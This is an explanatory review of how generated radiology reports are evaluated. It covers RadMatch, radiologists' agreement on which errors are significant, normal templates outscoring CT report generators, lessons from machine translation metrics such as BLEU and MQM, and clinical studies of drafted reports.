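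Unlike CRIMSON, RadMatch doesn't give urgent errors more weight. A missed pneumothorax and a missed enlarged heart each add one to the count. Developers can still look at the top two tiers separately. The 624 system-generated drafts in Xu and colleagues' RadEvalExpert dataset correctly reported only 20% of the critical and urgent findings.

### When a missing negative is critical

Suppose a patient is short of breath and the doctor orders a CT scan to look for a pulmonary embolism. If the report never mentions one, the doctor can't tell whether the radiologist ruled it out or forgot to address it, and has to decide without an answer whether to start blood thinners.

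RadMatch handles this by using the indication. If the indication names or implies a critical disease, every finding about that disease is critical, whether the disease is present or ruled out. Omitting "no pulmonary embolism" from this report therefore counts as missing a critical finding. On a routine screening scan, the same sentence is routine and omitting it carries no penalty. An embolism that is present is critical in either case, unless it is small and isolated.

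The rule has no effect when the indication is missing or vague, because RadMatch then treats every negative as routine. When indications are available, the rule can affect a large share of the score. In IU X-ray, the mostly normal collection that Pino and colleagues used, references have an average of 0.65 significant findings each, and about half of these are pertinent negatives.

A system can also earn this credit without looking at the image. Normal statements that the reference doesn't mention carry no penalty, so a system can improve its score by including all the common ones. On IU X-ray, an empty report averages 0.65 significant errors and a normal template averages 0.38. Wrongly denying a finding counts as an error, but sometimes no more than omitting it would. In the lymph node example, either would count as one error. The denial may be more dangerous, because it gives the doctor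 a reason to stop looking.

### What radiologists marked in 300 CT reports

Most earlier tests of metrics against radiologists' error counts used chest X-rays. Corbière and colleagues built a CT benchmark, *MetricEval-BodyCT* (2026), from 100 American reports, half on the chest and half on the abdomen and pelvis. They made three candidates from each report by rewriting it in a different style and planting up to seven errors, all meant to be clinically significant. Sixteen of the 300 candidates had no errors. Length and style did not vary with the number of errors, so a metric could not score well just by measuring either. The candidate's word count did almost as well as GREEN on ReXVal, but its tau here was 0.02.

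Four radiologists took part, and two of them read each candidate without knowing which errors the team had planted. They logged 1,582 errors in 600 readings. The candidates contained 1,072 planted errors, so the radiologists would have logged 2,144 if both readers had caught every one. They therefore overlooked or dismissed roughly a quarter of the planted errors. They raised only three false alarms in 32 readings of candidates with no planted errors.

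The radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged as significant. More than half of all the errors were invented findings, and the radiologists considered 71% of these insignificant, often because the added finding was benign. Other tests that plant errors without checking their significance may therefore penalize a metric for missing errors that radiologists would consider insignificant.

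The two readers of each report agreed well on the total number of errors, with a Kendall's tau of 0.69, but only moderately on the number of significant ones, with 0.40. The dataset's page reports agreement as a share of pairs of candidates made from the same reference. The readers agreed on which candidate had more errors in 90% of pairs, and on which had more significant errors in 76%.

Part of the drop comes from how few significant errors there were. Each reading averaged 2.64 errors, of which only 0.77 were significant, so a single disputed error can change a report's rank. In RadPref, radiologists marked more significant errors per report, and their agreement on them was higher (0.77), though still lower than their agreement on all errors (0.89).

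Radiologists' standards also seem to differ between studies. The table shows the average number of errors per report and RadMatch's count of significant errors for the same reports.

| Dataset | All errors | Significant errors | Share significant | RadMatch, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 1.64 | 1.17 | 71% | 1.17 |
| RadEvalExpert | 4.67 | 3.94 | 84% | 2.18 |
| RadPref | 2.64 | 1.36 | 52% | 1.40 |
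| MetricEval-BodyCT | 2.64 | 0.77 | 29% | 1.15 |

The errors differ, since RadEvalExpert contains drafts by real systems and MetricEval-BodyCT contains altered copies of accurate reports, but that probably doesn't explain the whole range from 29% to 84%. RadMatch applies the same written rules to every dataset. Its count nearly matches the radiologists' on two datasets, but is about half theirs on RadEvalExpert and about one and a half times theirs on MetricEval-BodyCT. Changing the rules to fit either of these last two datasets would make the count less accurate on the other.

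This disagreement is a problem for any metric based on severity. If two radiologists can't agree on whether an error is significant, they are unlikely to agree on whether it deserves a weight of 0.5 or 1, so a benchmark with two readers can't validate such fine distinctions. A metric may also agree closely with one panel only because it has the same threshold for significance. The most useful remedy would be to have more radiologists read each report and to publish each radiologist's marks separately.

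Some datasets leave out the disagreement between radiologists. In *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)*, Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues (2024) had two radiologists mark 100 system-generated reports and then discuss each one until they agreed. Calamida and colleagues acknowledge that different radiologists often gave different scores, but the published data contain only the agreed counts, so researchers who use them can't tell which counts were disputed.

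### Agreement with radiologists

The next table compares RadMatch with older metrics and with a single prompt that has the same judge, Gemma 4 31B, count the clinically significant errors. The values are Kendall's tau, where positive values mean agreement. The ReXVal column uses all errors, and the other columns use only significant ones.

| Measure | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
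|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | not available | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Single prompt | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | -0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

RadMatch outperforms every published metric in the table on all four datasets. Its largest lead, on RadEvalExpert, is partly misleading because drafts for some patients tend to contain more errors than drafts for others. When Corbière and colleagues compared only drafts for the same patient, the lead over CRIMSON fell from 0.27 to 0.10.

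On MetricEval-BodyCT, RadMatch agreed with the radiologists slightly more than they agreed with each other. This doesn't mean that it has reached the limit. Suppose that each radiologist's count is a shared judgment plus independent noise. The correlation between two radiologists is then the square of each one's correlation with the shared judgment:

correlation with the shared judgment = √0.40 = 0.63

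This formula is exact for ordinary correlation but only approximate for tau. Still, it suggests that a metric unaffected by individual readers' quirks could score well above 0.40.

MetricEval-BodyCT also tests some errors much better than others. RadMatch's total score had a correlation (tau) of 0.63 with the number of invented findings but only 0.08 with the number of missed findings, which made up 9% of the logged errors. Real systems often miss more findings than they invent. On CT-RATE, NV-Reason-CT missed or contradicted 1.29 significant findings per report and made 0.38 unsupported claims.

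The radiologists also ranked each set of three candidates by how well the impression answered the clinical question. RadMatch's tau on this ranking was only 0.38, even though it takes the indication into account, compared with 0.39 for CRIMSON and 0.67 for the radiologists with each other. This test used RadMatch's count of all errors, so it doesn't show whether the tiers help.

### Checking RadMatch's decisions

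Agreement on counts doesn't prove that a metric found the right errors, so three radiologists directly checked RadMatch's decisions on 60 examinations. One radiologist reviewed each examination. They confirmed 98.5% of its decisions about which findings match, and agreed that 93.6% of the errors it counted were real errors, significant or not.

They were less convinced by its judgments of significance. Of 100 errors that RadMatch labelled significant, they kept 75, lowered 21 to insignificant and rejected four. They also raised ten insignificant errors to significant and identified three significant ones that RadMatch had not recorded. RadMatch had labelled as significant 75 of the 88 errors they considered significant, or 85%.

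These figures probably make RadMatch look somewhat better than it is, because the radiologists saw its answers before giving their own, and it is easier to accept a plausible decision than to notice what is missing from it. Even so, the pattern matches the one on the CT reports, where radiologists agreed with each other more on what was wrong than on whether it mattered.

### One prompt does about as well

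It is unclear whether RadMatch's three stages are worth the trouble, because the single prompt agreed with the radiologists about as well on every dataset in the table. For all errors in MetricEval-BodyCT, the single prompt did better, with a tau of 0.66 against RadMatch's 0.53, almost matching the radiologists' 0.69. RadMatch also takes about 50 seconds for one pair of CT reports on two consumer graphics cards, although it can process many pairs at once.

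RadMatch separates significant errors from the rest better than the single prompt does. The single prompt was meant to count significant errors, but on MetricEval-BodyCT it returned an average of 2.40 per report. Radiologists found an average of 2.64 errors per report, of which 0.77 were significant. The single prompt's count also correlated about as well with insignificant errors (tau of 0.46) as with significant ones (0.42), while RadMatch correlated much better with significant errors (0.45) than with insignificant ones (0.17). The single prompt may be enough for ranking systems, but a developer who wants to know which errors a system makes, or a radiologist who wants to dispute one, needs RadMatch's record of findings.

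Corbière and colleagues also tried RadMatch with newer proprietary judges, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and found no clear gain in agreement. On ReXVal, Opus 5.5 was only 0.01 ahead of Gemma and the much older GPT-4.1. A stronger judge has little room to improve when radiologists agree with each other at only 0.81. A weak judge, however, can inflate the error count. MedGemma 1.5 4B often failed to produce a valid list of matches, and RadMatch treated the leftover findings as unmatched. With MedGemma as the judge, RadMatch counted 10.97 errors per CT report, about five times as many as with Gemma.

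### Report generators against a normal template

In 2021, Pino and colleagues found that giving every patient the same healthy report could score higher on BLEU than a real system. Corbière and colleagues repeated the comparison with a count of clinical errors, which doesn't reward matching words. For each collection, they took a typical normal report, or typical normal sentences, from the training data and used the same text for every patient. They compared this text with 13 CT systems on four collections (41 runs, because not every system ran on every collection) and ten chest X-ray systems on three (30 runs).

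The table gives significant errors per report. The last three columns count the systems that were statistically better than the template, indistinguishable from it or worse.

| Collection | Template | Best system | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin, abdominal CT | 5.34 | 5.38 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| AMOS-MM, abdominal CT | 2.41 | 2.79 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| CT-RATE, chest CT | 2.11 | 1.67 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
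| CTRG-Chest, chest CT | 2.39 | 2.63 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| IU X-ray | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 2.53 | 2.08 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| CheXpert Plus, chest X-ray | 2.98 | 2.19 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

On CT, 38 of the 41 runs did worse than the template. Jolia, which some of the same researchers had built, was one of the systems that did worse. On chest X-rays, CheXagent-2, CheXOne and MAIRA-2 each beat the template on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus. No system clearly beat it on IU X-ray, where most patients are healthy and the template is often right.

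Much of the CT result reflects how badly the systems transfer to unfamiliar data. In 27 of the 41 runs, the system had not trained on reports from the collection it was tested on, and all 27 did worse than the template. Of the other 14 runs, 11 did worse than the template, two did better and one matched it.

The template scores best because it contains almost no claims. On the Merlin collection, it misses nearly every significant finding, while the best system, nnFoundationViT, correctly reports about a quarter of them. nnFoundationViT misses 4.07 findings per report, compared with the template's 5.34, but it also adds 1.31 unsupported claims, which cancels the gain. A radiologist might still prefer its draft, because it points to some real abnormalities that the template misses. The ranking depends on counting an invented finding as equal to a missed one.

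Some unsupported claims may also be true findings that the radiologist left out of the reference. On the Merlin collection, the best system would tie with the template if 3% of its unsupported claims did not count as errors, so the order there is fragile. On AMOS-MM, a tie would require 69%. The systems also had no access to earlier scans, yet were penalized for failing to call a finding new. Removing that penalty lowers the count by at most 0.11 errors per report, but that is enough for nnFoundationViT to beat the template on the Merlin collection.

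Other evidence suggests that some systems describe a typical patient rather than the one on the scan. On CT-RATE, CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of the patients whose reference report mentioned it and in 49% of those whose reference report did not. NV-Reason-CT's figures were 47% and 11%, so its reports depended much more on the image.

ROUGE-L scores would not have shown this difference. On CT-RATE, NV-Reason-CT had the fewest significant errors of the 11 systems (1.67) but a ROUGE-L of only 0.250, while BTB3D had the most errors (3.86) and a higher ROUGE-L of 0.299. The template had the highest ROUGE-L of all, 0.448. It also scored highest on BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and GREEN, although two systems made fewer significant errors than it did.

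The model Merlin reported a hysterectomy, the removal of the uterus, in 86% of the examinations in the Merlin collection whose reference described a prostate, and in 76% of such examinations in AMOS-MM. Few doctors would be misled by this error, but it shows that the model's statements about surgery are often not based on the scan.

One line in RadMatch's severity rules could also determine whether Merlin does better than the template, a report written without looking at the scan. RadMatch treats any removed organ as notable, and false claims of surgery make up more than 90% of Merlin's 1.52 unsupported significant claims per report. If RadMatch treated removed organs as routine, Merlin's total would fall from 6.50 to about 5.13, below the template's 5.34. This estimate is rough, because missed operations would no longer count against the template and correctly reported ones would no longer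 count in Merlin's favor.

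## Machine translation's move from BLEU to weighted errors

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to rank translation systems, and it worked well enough that most of the field adopted it. Since 2021, the main yearly comparison of translation metrics has relied largely on people who mark errors and grade their severity, much as radiologists did for ReXVal.

### BLEU as a way to rank systems

BLEU scores thousands of sentences in seconds and always gives the same text the same score. Papineni and colleagues had good evidence that it ranked systems correctly. They had two groups of ten people rate 250 translated sentences from five English versions of the same Chinese news stories, three by commercial systems and two by human translators. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the group that read only English and 0.96 for the group that also read Chinese.

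But there were only five versions, and their scores fell into two clusters. The best machine translation scored 0.093 and the weaker human one 0.193. Any measure that separated people from machines this clearly would have had a high correlation, even if it had ranked the three machines in the wrong order.

### One score for thousands of translations

Four years later, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, showed how many different sentences can share a BLEU score. BLEU takes no account of the order in which matching phrases appear. If a candidate has k words and b matching pairs of neighbouring words, we can cut it wherever a pair fails to match and rearrange the pieces without lowering the score:

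possible arrangements = (k - b)!

One of their examples, about a prisoner's flight to Miami, has 18 tokens and ten matching pairs. That gives 8!, or 40,320, arrangements, nearly all of them nonsense. Some longer sentences have more than 10^73. Words that match nothing can also be replaced without lowering the score, so "when" and "taken" could become "black" and "helicopters".

A candidate can be rearranged in fewer ways as it gets closer to its reference, so a report that copies the reference except for one "no" leaves hardly anything to rearrange.

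Callison-Burch and colleagues also found a case where BLEU misjudged a whole system. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. People had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. One of its sentences correctly reported that an Iranian minister "will not attend" a conference, where the reference had "would boycott". A rival's sentence left out the boycott but shared 27 words with the references, compared with 24 for the correct sentence. Two judges gave the correct sentence 5 and 4 out of 5 for meaning, and the rival's 3 and 2.

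BLEU explained only 14% of the variation in the ratings for meaning across all seven entries, but 87% when the human-assisted entry was excluded. The other six were statistical systems of the same kind, and most of their developers had tuned them to maximise BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore recommended BLEU for tracking changes to one system and for comparing similar systems. They advised against using it to look for improvements that occur rarely in a test set, and a drop in missed pneumothoraces would be such an improvement.

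### BLEU as a surrogate endpoint

Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. He compared BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as the amount of virus in the blood in a trial of an AIDS drug. Researchers can measure such an endpoint quickly, but it is useful only if it predicts whether patients live longer or better. He used the standard of a German institute that assesses medical treatments, which generally expects a correlation of at least 0.7.

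Most of the correlations for ranking translation systems met that standard, but most of those for single translations did not. BLEU also did poorly on text that programs generate for purposes other than translation, a category that includes radiology reports.

In ten yearly evaluations of German-to-English news translation, BLEU's correlation with human rankings ranged from 0.12 to 0.90. For English-to-German, it ranged from -0.43 to 0.83. A high correlation on one test set is therefore weak evidence that BLEU will match human rankings on the next. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the text, and all of its correlations were low or negative.

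### Marking errors by type and severity

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces an overall rating with a list of errors. A professional translator compares the translation with the source text, marks the words that are wrong, and gives each error a severity and a type, such as omission or awkward style. The score is the sum of the penalties for these errors, so another translator can trace it to particular words and dispute the judgments.

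In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) published MQM annotations for more than 100,000 segments translated from English to German or Chinese to English in the 2020 evaluation at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The annotators were translators who could see the whole document. They marked an error as major if it might mislead or confuse the reader, because it changed the meaning significantly or appeared in a prominent place, and as minor if it was noticeable but not misleading.

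| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Text that does not translate the source at all | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |

The team set these penalties by fixing the minor one at 1, trying values from 1 to 10 for major errors, and choosing the combination that kept the ranking of systems most stable when they resampled the test set. Stability is a sensible criterion for a ranking, but it doesn't measure harm, so it is no reason to think that a major error is five times as bad as a minor one.

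MQM rankings differed sharply from those based on the original WMT ratings, in which people gave each translation an overall score. For English to German, MQM put all three human translations above all seven machine translations, while the WMT ratings had placed the same human translations first, fourth and last of the ten. The one in last place was a deliberate paraphrase, so people who give only an overall score may also penalise unusual wording. Freitag and colleagues also collected ratings from crowd workers on a seven-point scale, and these correlated weakly with MQM. Some embedding-based metrics agreed with MQM better than the crowd workers did.

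Professional translators disagree too. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement of 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, though this was still higher than their agreement on overall ratings.

### A reversed dose and a clumsy phrase

Suppose a leaflet should read, "Do not take more than two tablets a day. Drink plenty of water." One translation reverses the dosage instruction, and another is correct but clumsy.

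| Translation | MQM penalty | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Take more than two tablets a day. Drink plenty of water." | 5 | 0.83 |
| "Do not take more than two tablets a day. Drink water in large quantity." | 1 | 0.74 |

The translation that tells the patient to take an overdose gets a higher BLEU score than the clumsy one, because all 11 of its words match the reference and it loses marks only for being two words short. Under MQM, the clumsy translation scores higher.

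The MQM penalty for the overdose is still mild, at 5 points. Six clumsy phrases would add up to 6 points, so a safe but badly written leaflet would score worse than this dangerous one. A misleading football headline would also receive 5. Complete gibberish receives 25, although a patient would immediately see that something was wrong and might ask a pharmacist. Some versions of MQM add a critical level above major, where the overdose would clearly belong.

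### Where the metrics stand

WMT tests automatic metrics against human judgments every year. The organisers subtitled their 2022 report "Stop Using BLEU" and recommended neural metrics, most of which learn from human ratings. The 2025 results are less one-sided. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics and language models on 16 language pairs. Annotators used MQM for only two of the pairs. For the rest they used Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler method in which they marked errors without classifying them and then scored the whole translation from 0 to 100.

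The table gives averages for the 14 pairs that had human references. The system columns show roughly how often a metric ranked two translation systems in the same order as people did, adjusted for how certain each difference was. The middle column leaves out systems whose developers had probably tuned them on automatic metrics. The last column shows how often a metric correctly compared two translations of the same passage.

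| Metric | All systems | Without tuned systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| chrF (matches runs of characters) | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.764 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 (learned from ratings) | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 (learned from ratings) | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| TASER-Ref (prompts OpenAI's o3) | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.549 |
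| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4, simple prompt | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.352 |
| SENTINEL-CAND (sees only the translation) | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
| SENTINEL-SRC (sees only the source) | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

LLM judges were clearly the best at ranking systems. The learned metrics did worse than BLEU, partly because developers now train translation systems to score well on them. When Lavie and colleagues removed those systems, COMET-22 matched BLEU. They warn against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. Training a report generator on GREEN and then evaluating it with GREEN creates the same problem.

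No method did well on single passages. SENTINEL-CAND slightly outperformed GPT-4.1 without using the source or the reference, so some of the agreement with people may come simply from measuring fluency. Ties may also have lowered the language models' scores. SENTINEL-SRC doesn't use the translation, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score and can be right only when the human scores also tie. Its 0.193 suggests that about a fifth of the pairs were ties. A language model that often gives several translations the same round number would lose points whenever the human scores differed.

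The older metrics also depend heavily on good references. BLEU's agreement with human rankings of systems was 0.15 lower for language pairs with poor references than for those with excellent ones. Small differences in BLEU mean little regardless of reference quality. Lavie and colleagues estimate that two systems must differ by 3.0 BLEU points, on a scale of 100, for an 80% chance that human ratings will also differ significantly, but researchers have often treated 0.5 points as enough.

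Lavie and colleagues also tested whether metrics could find catastrophic translations, defined as those an annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. In Serbian, where some systems had used Latin letters instead of the required Cyrillic, a second annotator identified the catastrophic translations with an F1 of 86%. GPT-4.1 reached 74%, BERTScore 50% and BLEU 18%, even with the best possible cut-off for each metric. In Russian, however, the second annotator reached only 13%, the same as SENTINEL-SRC, so the two annotators hardly agreed on which translations were catastrophic.

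Human annotations are incomplete. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had highly skilled professionals annotate translations with a new method, RATE, and compared the errors they marked with those WMT's annotators had marked. The professionals found 90% of the errors in the WMT annotations, but the WMT annotators had found only 21% of the errors the professionals marked. Two automatic detectors found 81% to 85% of the errors in the WMT annotations and only 33% to 44% of those the professionals marked. A metric can therefore seem to catch nearly all errors when the annotators it is compared with have missed most of them. Some of the additional errors may be trivial, since RATE's lowest grade covers "negligible or arguable" ones.

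In 2026, WMT added the task of picking out translations with no errors, which is closer to what a hospital needs. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe their entry, which prompts GPT-5.4 for a score without asking it to list errors. The annotation method was new, so they had to choose a cut-off without knowing how strict the annotators would be. They looked for prompts whose accuracy changed little when the cut-off moved, even if another prompt had a higher peak accuracy. The same approach would suit a hospital whose radiologists disagree about which errors are significant.

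The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the organisers' 2026 findings under a title that describes compact open models as competitive evaluators. That fits the radiology results, where the open model Gemma did about as well as proprietary judges.

### Negation, numbers and names

Average agreement is a weak test of how metrics handle reversed negations, because ordinary translations contain few of them. Researchers therefore build challenge sets, which pair a good translation with one that contains a chosen kind of error. In the 2021 evaluation, most metrics were poor at penalising translations that reversed a negation. *Linguistically Motivated Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics Based on a Challenge Set* (Avramidis and Macketanz, 2022) tested metrics on about 20,000 examples in German and English, covering more than 100 linguistic phenomena. The metrics did worst on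 names and terminology, and particularly on units of measurement, where an error can turn a 5 mm nodule into a 5 cm mass.

Language models do better. *How Small Can You Go?* tested models with fewer than two billion parameters on English-to-German errors that alter the meaning. After further training, a model with one billion parameters identified translations containing such errors with an F1 of 0.98 on one test set. The smallest models, with about 0.6 billion parameters, missed too many errors in names and numbers.

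Lavie and colleagues report that the challenge sets in the 2025 evaluation exposed other weaknesses in the metrics, which still gave credit to fluent text with irrelevant content and were unstable on very poor translations. The first weakness could inflate the score of a generated report that fluently describes a typical patient instead of the one scanned.

### Live subtitles and errors that viewers can't notice

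Television subtitlers use a second scheme with severity weights. For live programmes, a subtitler often repeats the speech into a speech recognition program, which produces the text. Romero-Fresco and Martínez (2015), in *Accuracy Rate in Live Subtitling*, describe the NER model, which scores the result:

accuracy = (N - E - R) / N × 100

N is the number of words in the subtitles, E is the weighted total of the subtitler's editing errors, and R is the weighted total of recognition errors. A minor error counts 0.25, a standard error 0.5 and a serious error 1. Subtitles need a score of at least 98% to be acceptable. Leaving out words doesn't lower the score if no information is lost, so a subtitler can summarize without penalty.

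The grades depend largely on whether viewers can tell that something is wrong. A standard error may produce nonsense or omit information. A serious error gives viewers false information that they have no reason to doubt, such as "50" for "15". This is almost the reverse of the MQM penalties above, which are highest for obvious nonsense. If a program turned "no pneumothorax" into "no new motor axe", a doctor would know to check, but if it dropped the "no", the report would still make sense, and the NER model would rightly count the error as serious.

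The 98% threshold would not make a medical report safe, however. A 100-word report with one serious error would score 99%, and one with two would still pass. The threshold suits a long broadcast, where viewers can tolerate an occasional false statement, but the correct words in a medical report do not make up for a falsely reported pneumothorax.

### From translations to medical reports

The most useful practice radiology can take from MQM is having professionals mark specific errors instead of giving an overall impression. ReXVal and the later radiology benchmarks already work this way. Some translation researchers also measure the worst errors separately. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) leaves out RATE's lowest severity level, groups the other four into minor and major errors, and reports how many of the major errors each evaluator finds.

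Omissions are harder to judge in radiology than in translation. A faithful translation should convey everything in the source text, but a radiology report includes only some of what is on the image, and what it needs to include depends on why the doctor ordered the scan.

The severity grades transfer even less well, because MQM bases severity on whether an error would mislead the reader. Putting an old, harmless scar in the wrong lung misleads the reader as much as putting a pneumothorax there, so both would be major errors and carry a 5-point penalty. Only the misplaced pneumothorax could lead a doctor to drain the wrong side. CRIMSON's weights distinguish the two findings, but they too rest on expert judgment rather than measured harm.

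Reiter's objection to BLEU therefore also applies to these newer scores. He argued that researchers should check a metric against how a system's output affects real users, for example by measuring how long translators take to correct it. For draft radiology reports, that would mean recording how long radiologists spend on corrections and which errors remain in the reports they sign.

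## Draft reports in clinical use

Some hospitals now give radiologists generated drafts to edit, so researchers can study the effects on real users, as Reiter recommended. These studies give fairly good evidence about how drafts affect reporting time, but much weaker evidence about dangerous errors.

### Twenty junior radiologists in China

In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Janus-Pro-CXR, a small system based on an open model from DeepSeek. The system can draft a chest X-ray report on a laptop in one or two seconds.

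The trial, held at three hospitals, randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists to two groups of ten. One group edited the system's drafts, and the other wrote reports unaided. For each of 296 patients, one member of each group produced a report, and a senior radiologist then revised the reports before the hospital issued a final version. Five experienced radiologists rated the juniors' reports for quality and, using the RADPEER peer-review scale, for agreement with the reference.

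| Outcome | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Agreement score | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Seconds per report | 147.6 | 120.6 |
| Seconds per report, three or more findings | 197.6 | 165.1 |
| Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | 36.1% | 52.4% |

The drafts cut reporting time by 18%, and quality rose slightly. For 54.3% of patients, most of the five raters preferred the report written with a draft when they had to choose between the two. For the other 45.7%, most preferred the unaided report. The statistical tests compared patients rather than radiologists. With only ten radiologists in each group, one or two unusually good ones could account for part of the difference in quality.

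The pneumonia figures are harder to interpret. Both groups read the same X-rays, so their reports must have disagreed about pneumonia for at least 48 patients. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn an uncertain observation into a firm diagnosis. The juniors may also have accepted false pneumonias from the drafts. The study can't separate these explanations, because its reference was the issued report, which a senior radiologist had prepared from the juniors' reports. If a junior and the senior both accepted a false pneumonia, it would have counted as correct.

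The system's text scores are a poor guide to how experts would judge its reports. Its RadGraph F1 was 25.8 out of 100 on MIMIC-CXR and 58.6 on reports from the 27 Chinese hospitals that had supplied its last round of training data. It learned the hospitals' writing style from that data, and raters who looked only at the language found it hard to tell its reports from radiologists' reports. But when they judged 300 of these reports on content as well, most raters preferred the system's version for only 15.3% of patients.

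### 11,980 drafts at Northwestern

The largest study comes from Northwestern Medicine, a network of 12 hospitals based in Chicago. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists had edited from drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they began using drafts. The average time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists who never used the drafts showed no change in speed over the same period, so a general speed-up at the hospitals probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the study was not randomised, and radiologists selected the draft from a menu of templates, so they may have used it more often for easy cases.

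Other radiologists then rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The number of reports that needed a later correction also barely changed, from 16 before to 17 after.

Neither check would be likely to detect a rare, dangerous effect. If the drafts caused one more missed pneumothorax in every 1,000 reports, the 400 reviewed reports that began as drafts would contain an average of 0.4 of these errors. Later corrections are no more reliable, because they include only the errors that somebody noticed.

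The same team also tested whether the drafts could be used to flag urgent cases of pneumothorax. A program searched the draft reports for 97,651 X-rays for an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention, but doctors did not see its alerts. The radiologists' final reports recorded 33 such cases, and the program flagged 24 of them. In the other nine, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax, though the radiologists had described eight of these as small, suspected or uncertain.

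But the system also found a large pneumothorax that people had missed in a preliminary reading. An emergency department had sent the patient home after that reading, and called the patient back six hours later.

### Editing time and harm

Huang and colleagues measured how much the Northwestern radiologists changed the drafts with the word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words added + words deleted) / words in the draft

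The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays. Although drafts for the other X-rays needed about twice as many changes, the team found no evidence that they saved less time.

The word error rate is also a poor measure of how dangerous a draft's errors are. In a 50-word draft, restoring a missing "no" adds 0.02 to the rate, while rewriting a correct 15-word passage in the radiologist's preferred style can add 0.30 and makes no difference to the patient. If the radiologist doesn't notice the missing "no" and leaves the draft unchanged, its word error rate is zero.

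Much of a physician's work on a draft report is checking text that turns out to be correct. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed drafts for 24 patients with chronic diseases. They changed only about 8% of the content but reported no clear time savings, because they were responsible for every statement and had to verify each one. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of drafted replies to patients in which unnecessary details, as well as errors, gave physicians more to edit.

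A tool that suggests parts of a report saved less time than one that drafts the whole report. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists reported 50 X-rays with and without such a suggestion tool. Writing time fell by 7.8% overall, which could be due to chance, but by 18.3% for complex reports. The radiologists who accepted the most suggestions saved the most time. A hospital that judged the tool by time alone would therefore favour radiologists who accept suggestions readily, whether or not they check them.

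### Edit distance on consultation notes

Simple text metrics predict editing work better than they predict harm. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis et al., 2022) used 57 mock consultations between doctors and patients. For each one, five general practitioners listened to the recording, then corrected five notes, four generated by various models and one written by the consulting doctor. They also listed every incorrect statement and every omission.

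The team compared 18 automatic metrics with the time spent on corrections. One was Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. It does not depend on what the words mean. The table gives Spearman correlations with editing time for three choices of reference, with signs adjusted so that positive values mean agreement.

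| Metric | Consulting doctor's note | Evaluator's own notes | Corrected version of the same note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

Levenshtein distance came first with all three references. Its result with the corrected note as the reference is partly circular, because the distance measures the same changes that took up the editing time, and this comparison requires a clinician to correct the note first. Levenshtein distance still beat BERTScore when the reference was the consulting doctor's note, the setup closest to how developers normally use metrics. ROUGE-L and BLEU did slightly worse than counting the sentences in the generated note, which had a correlation of 0.41 with editing time.

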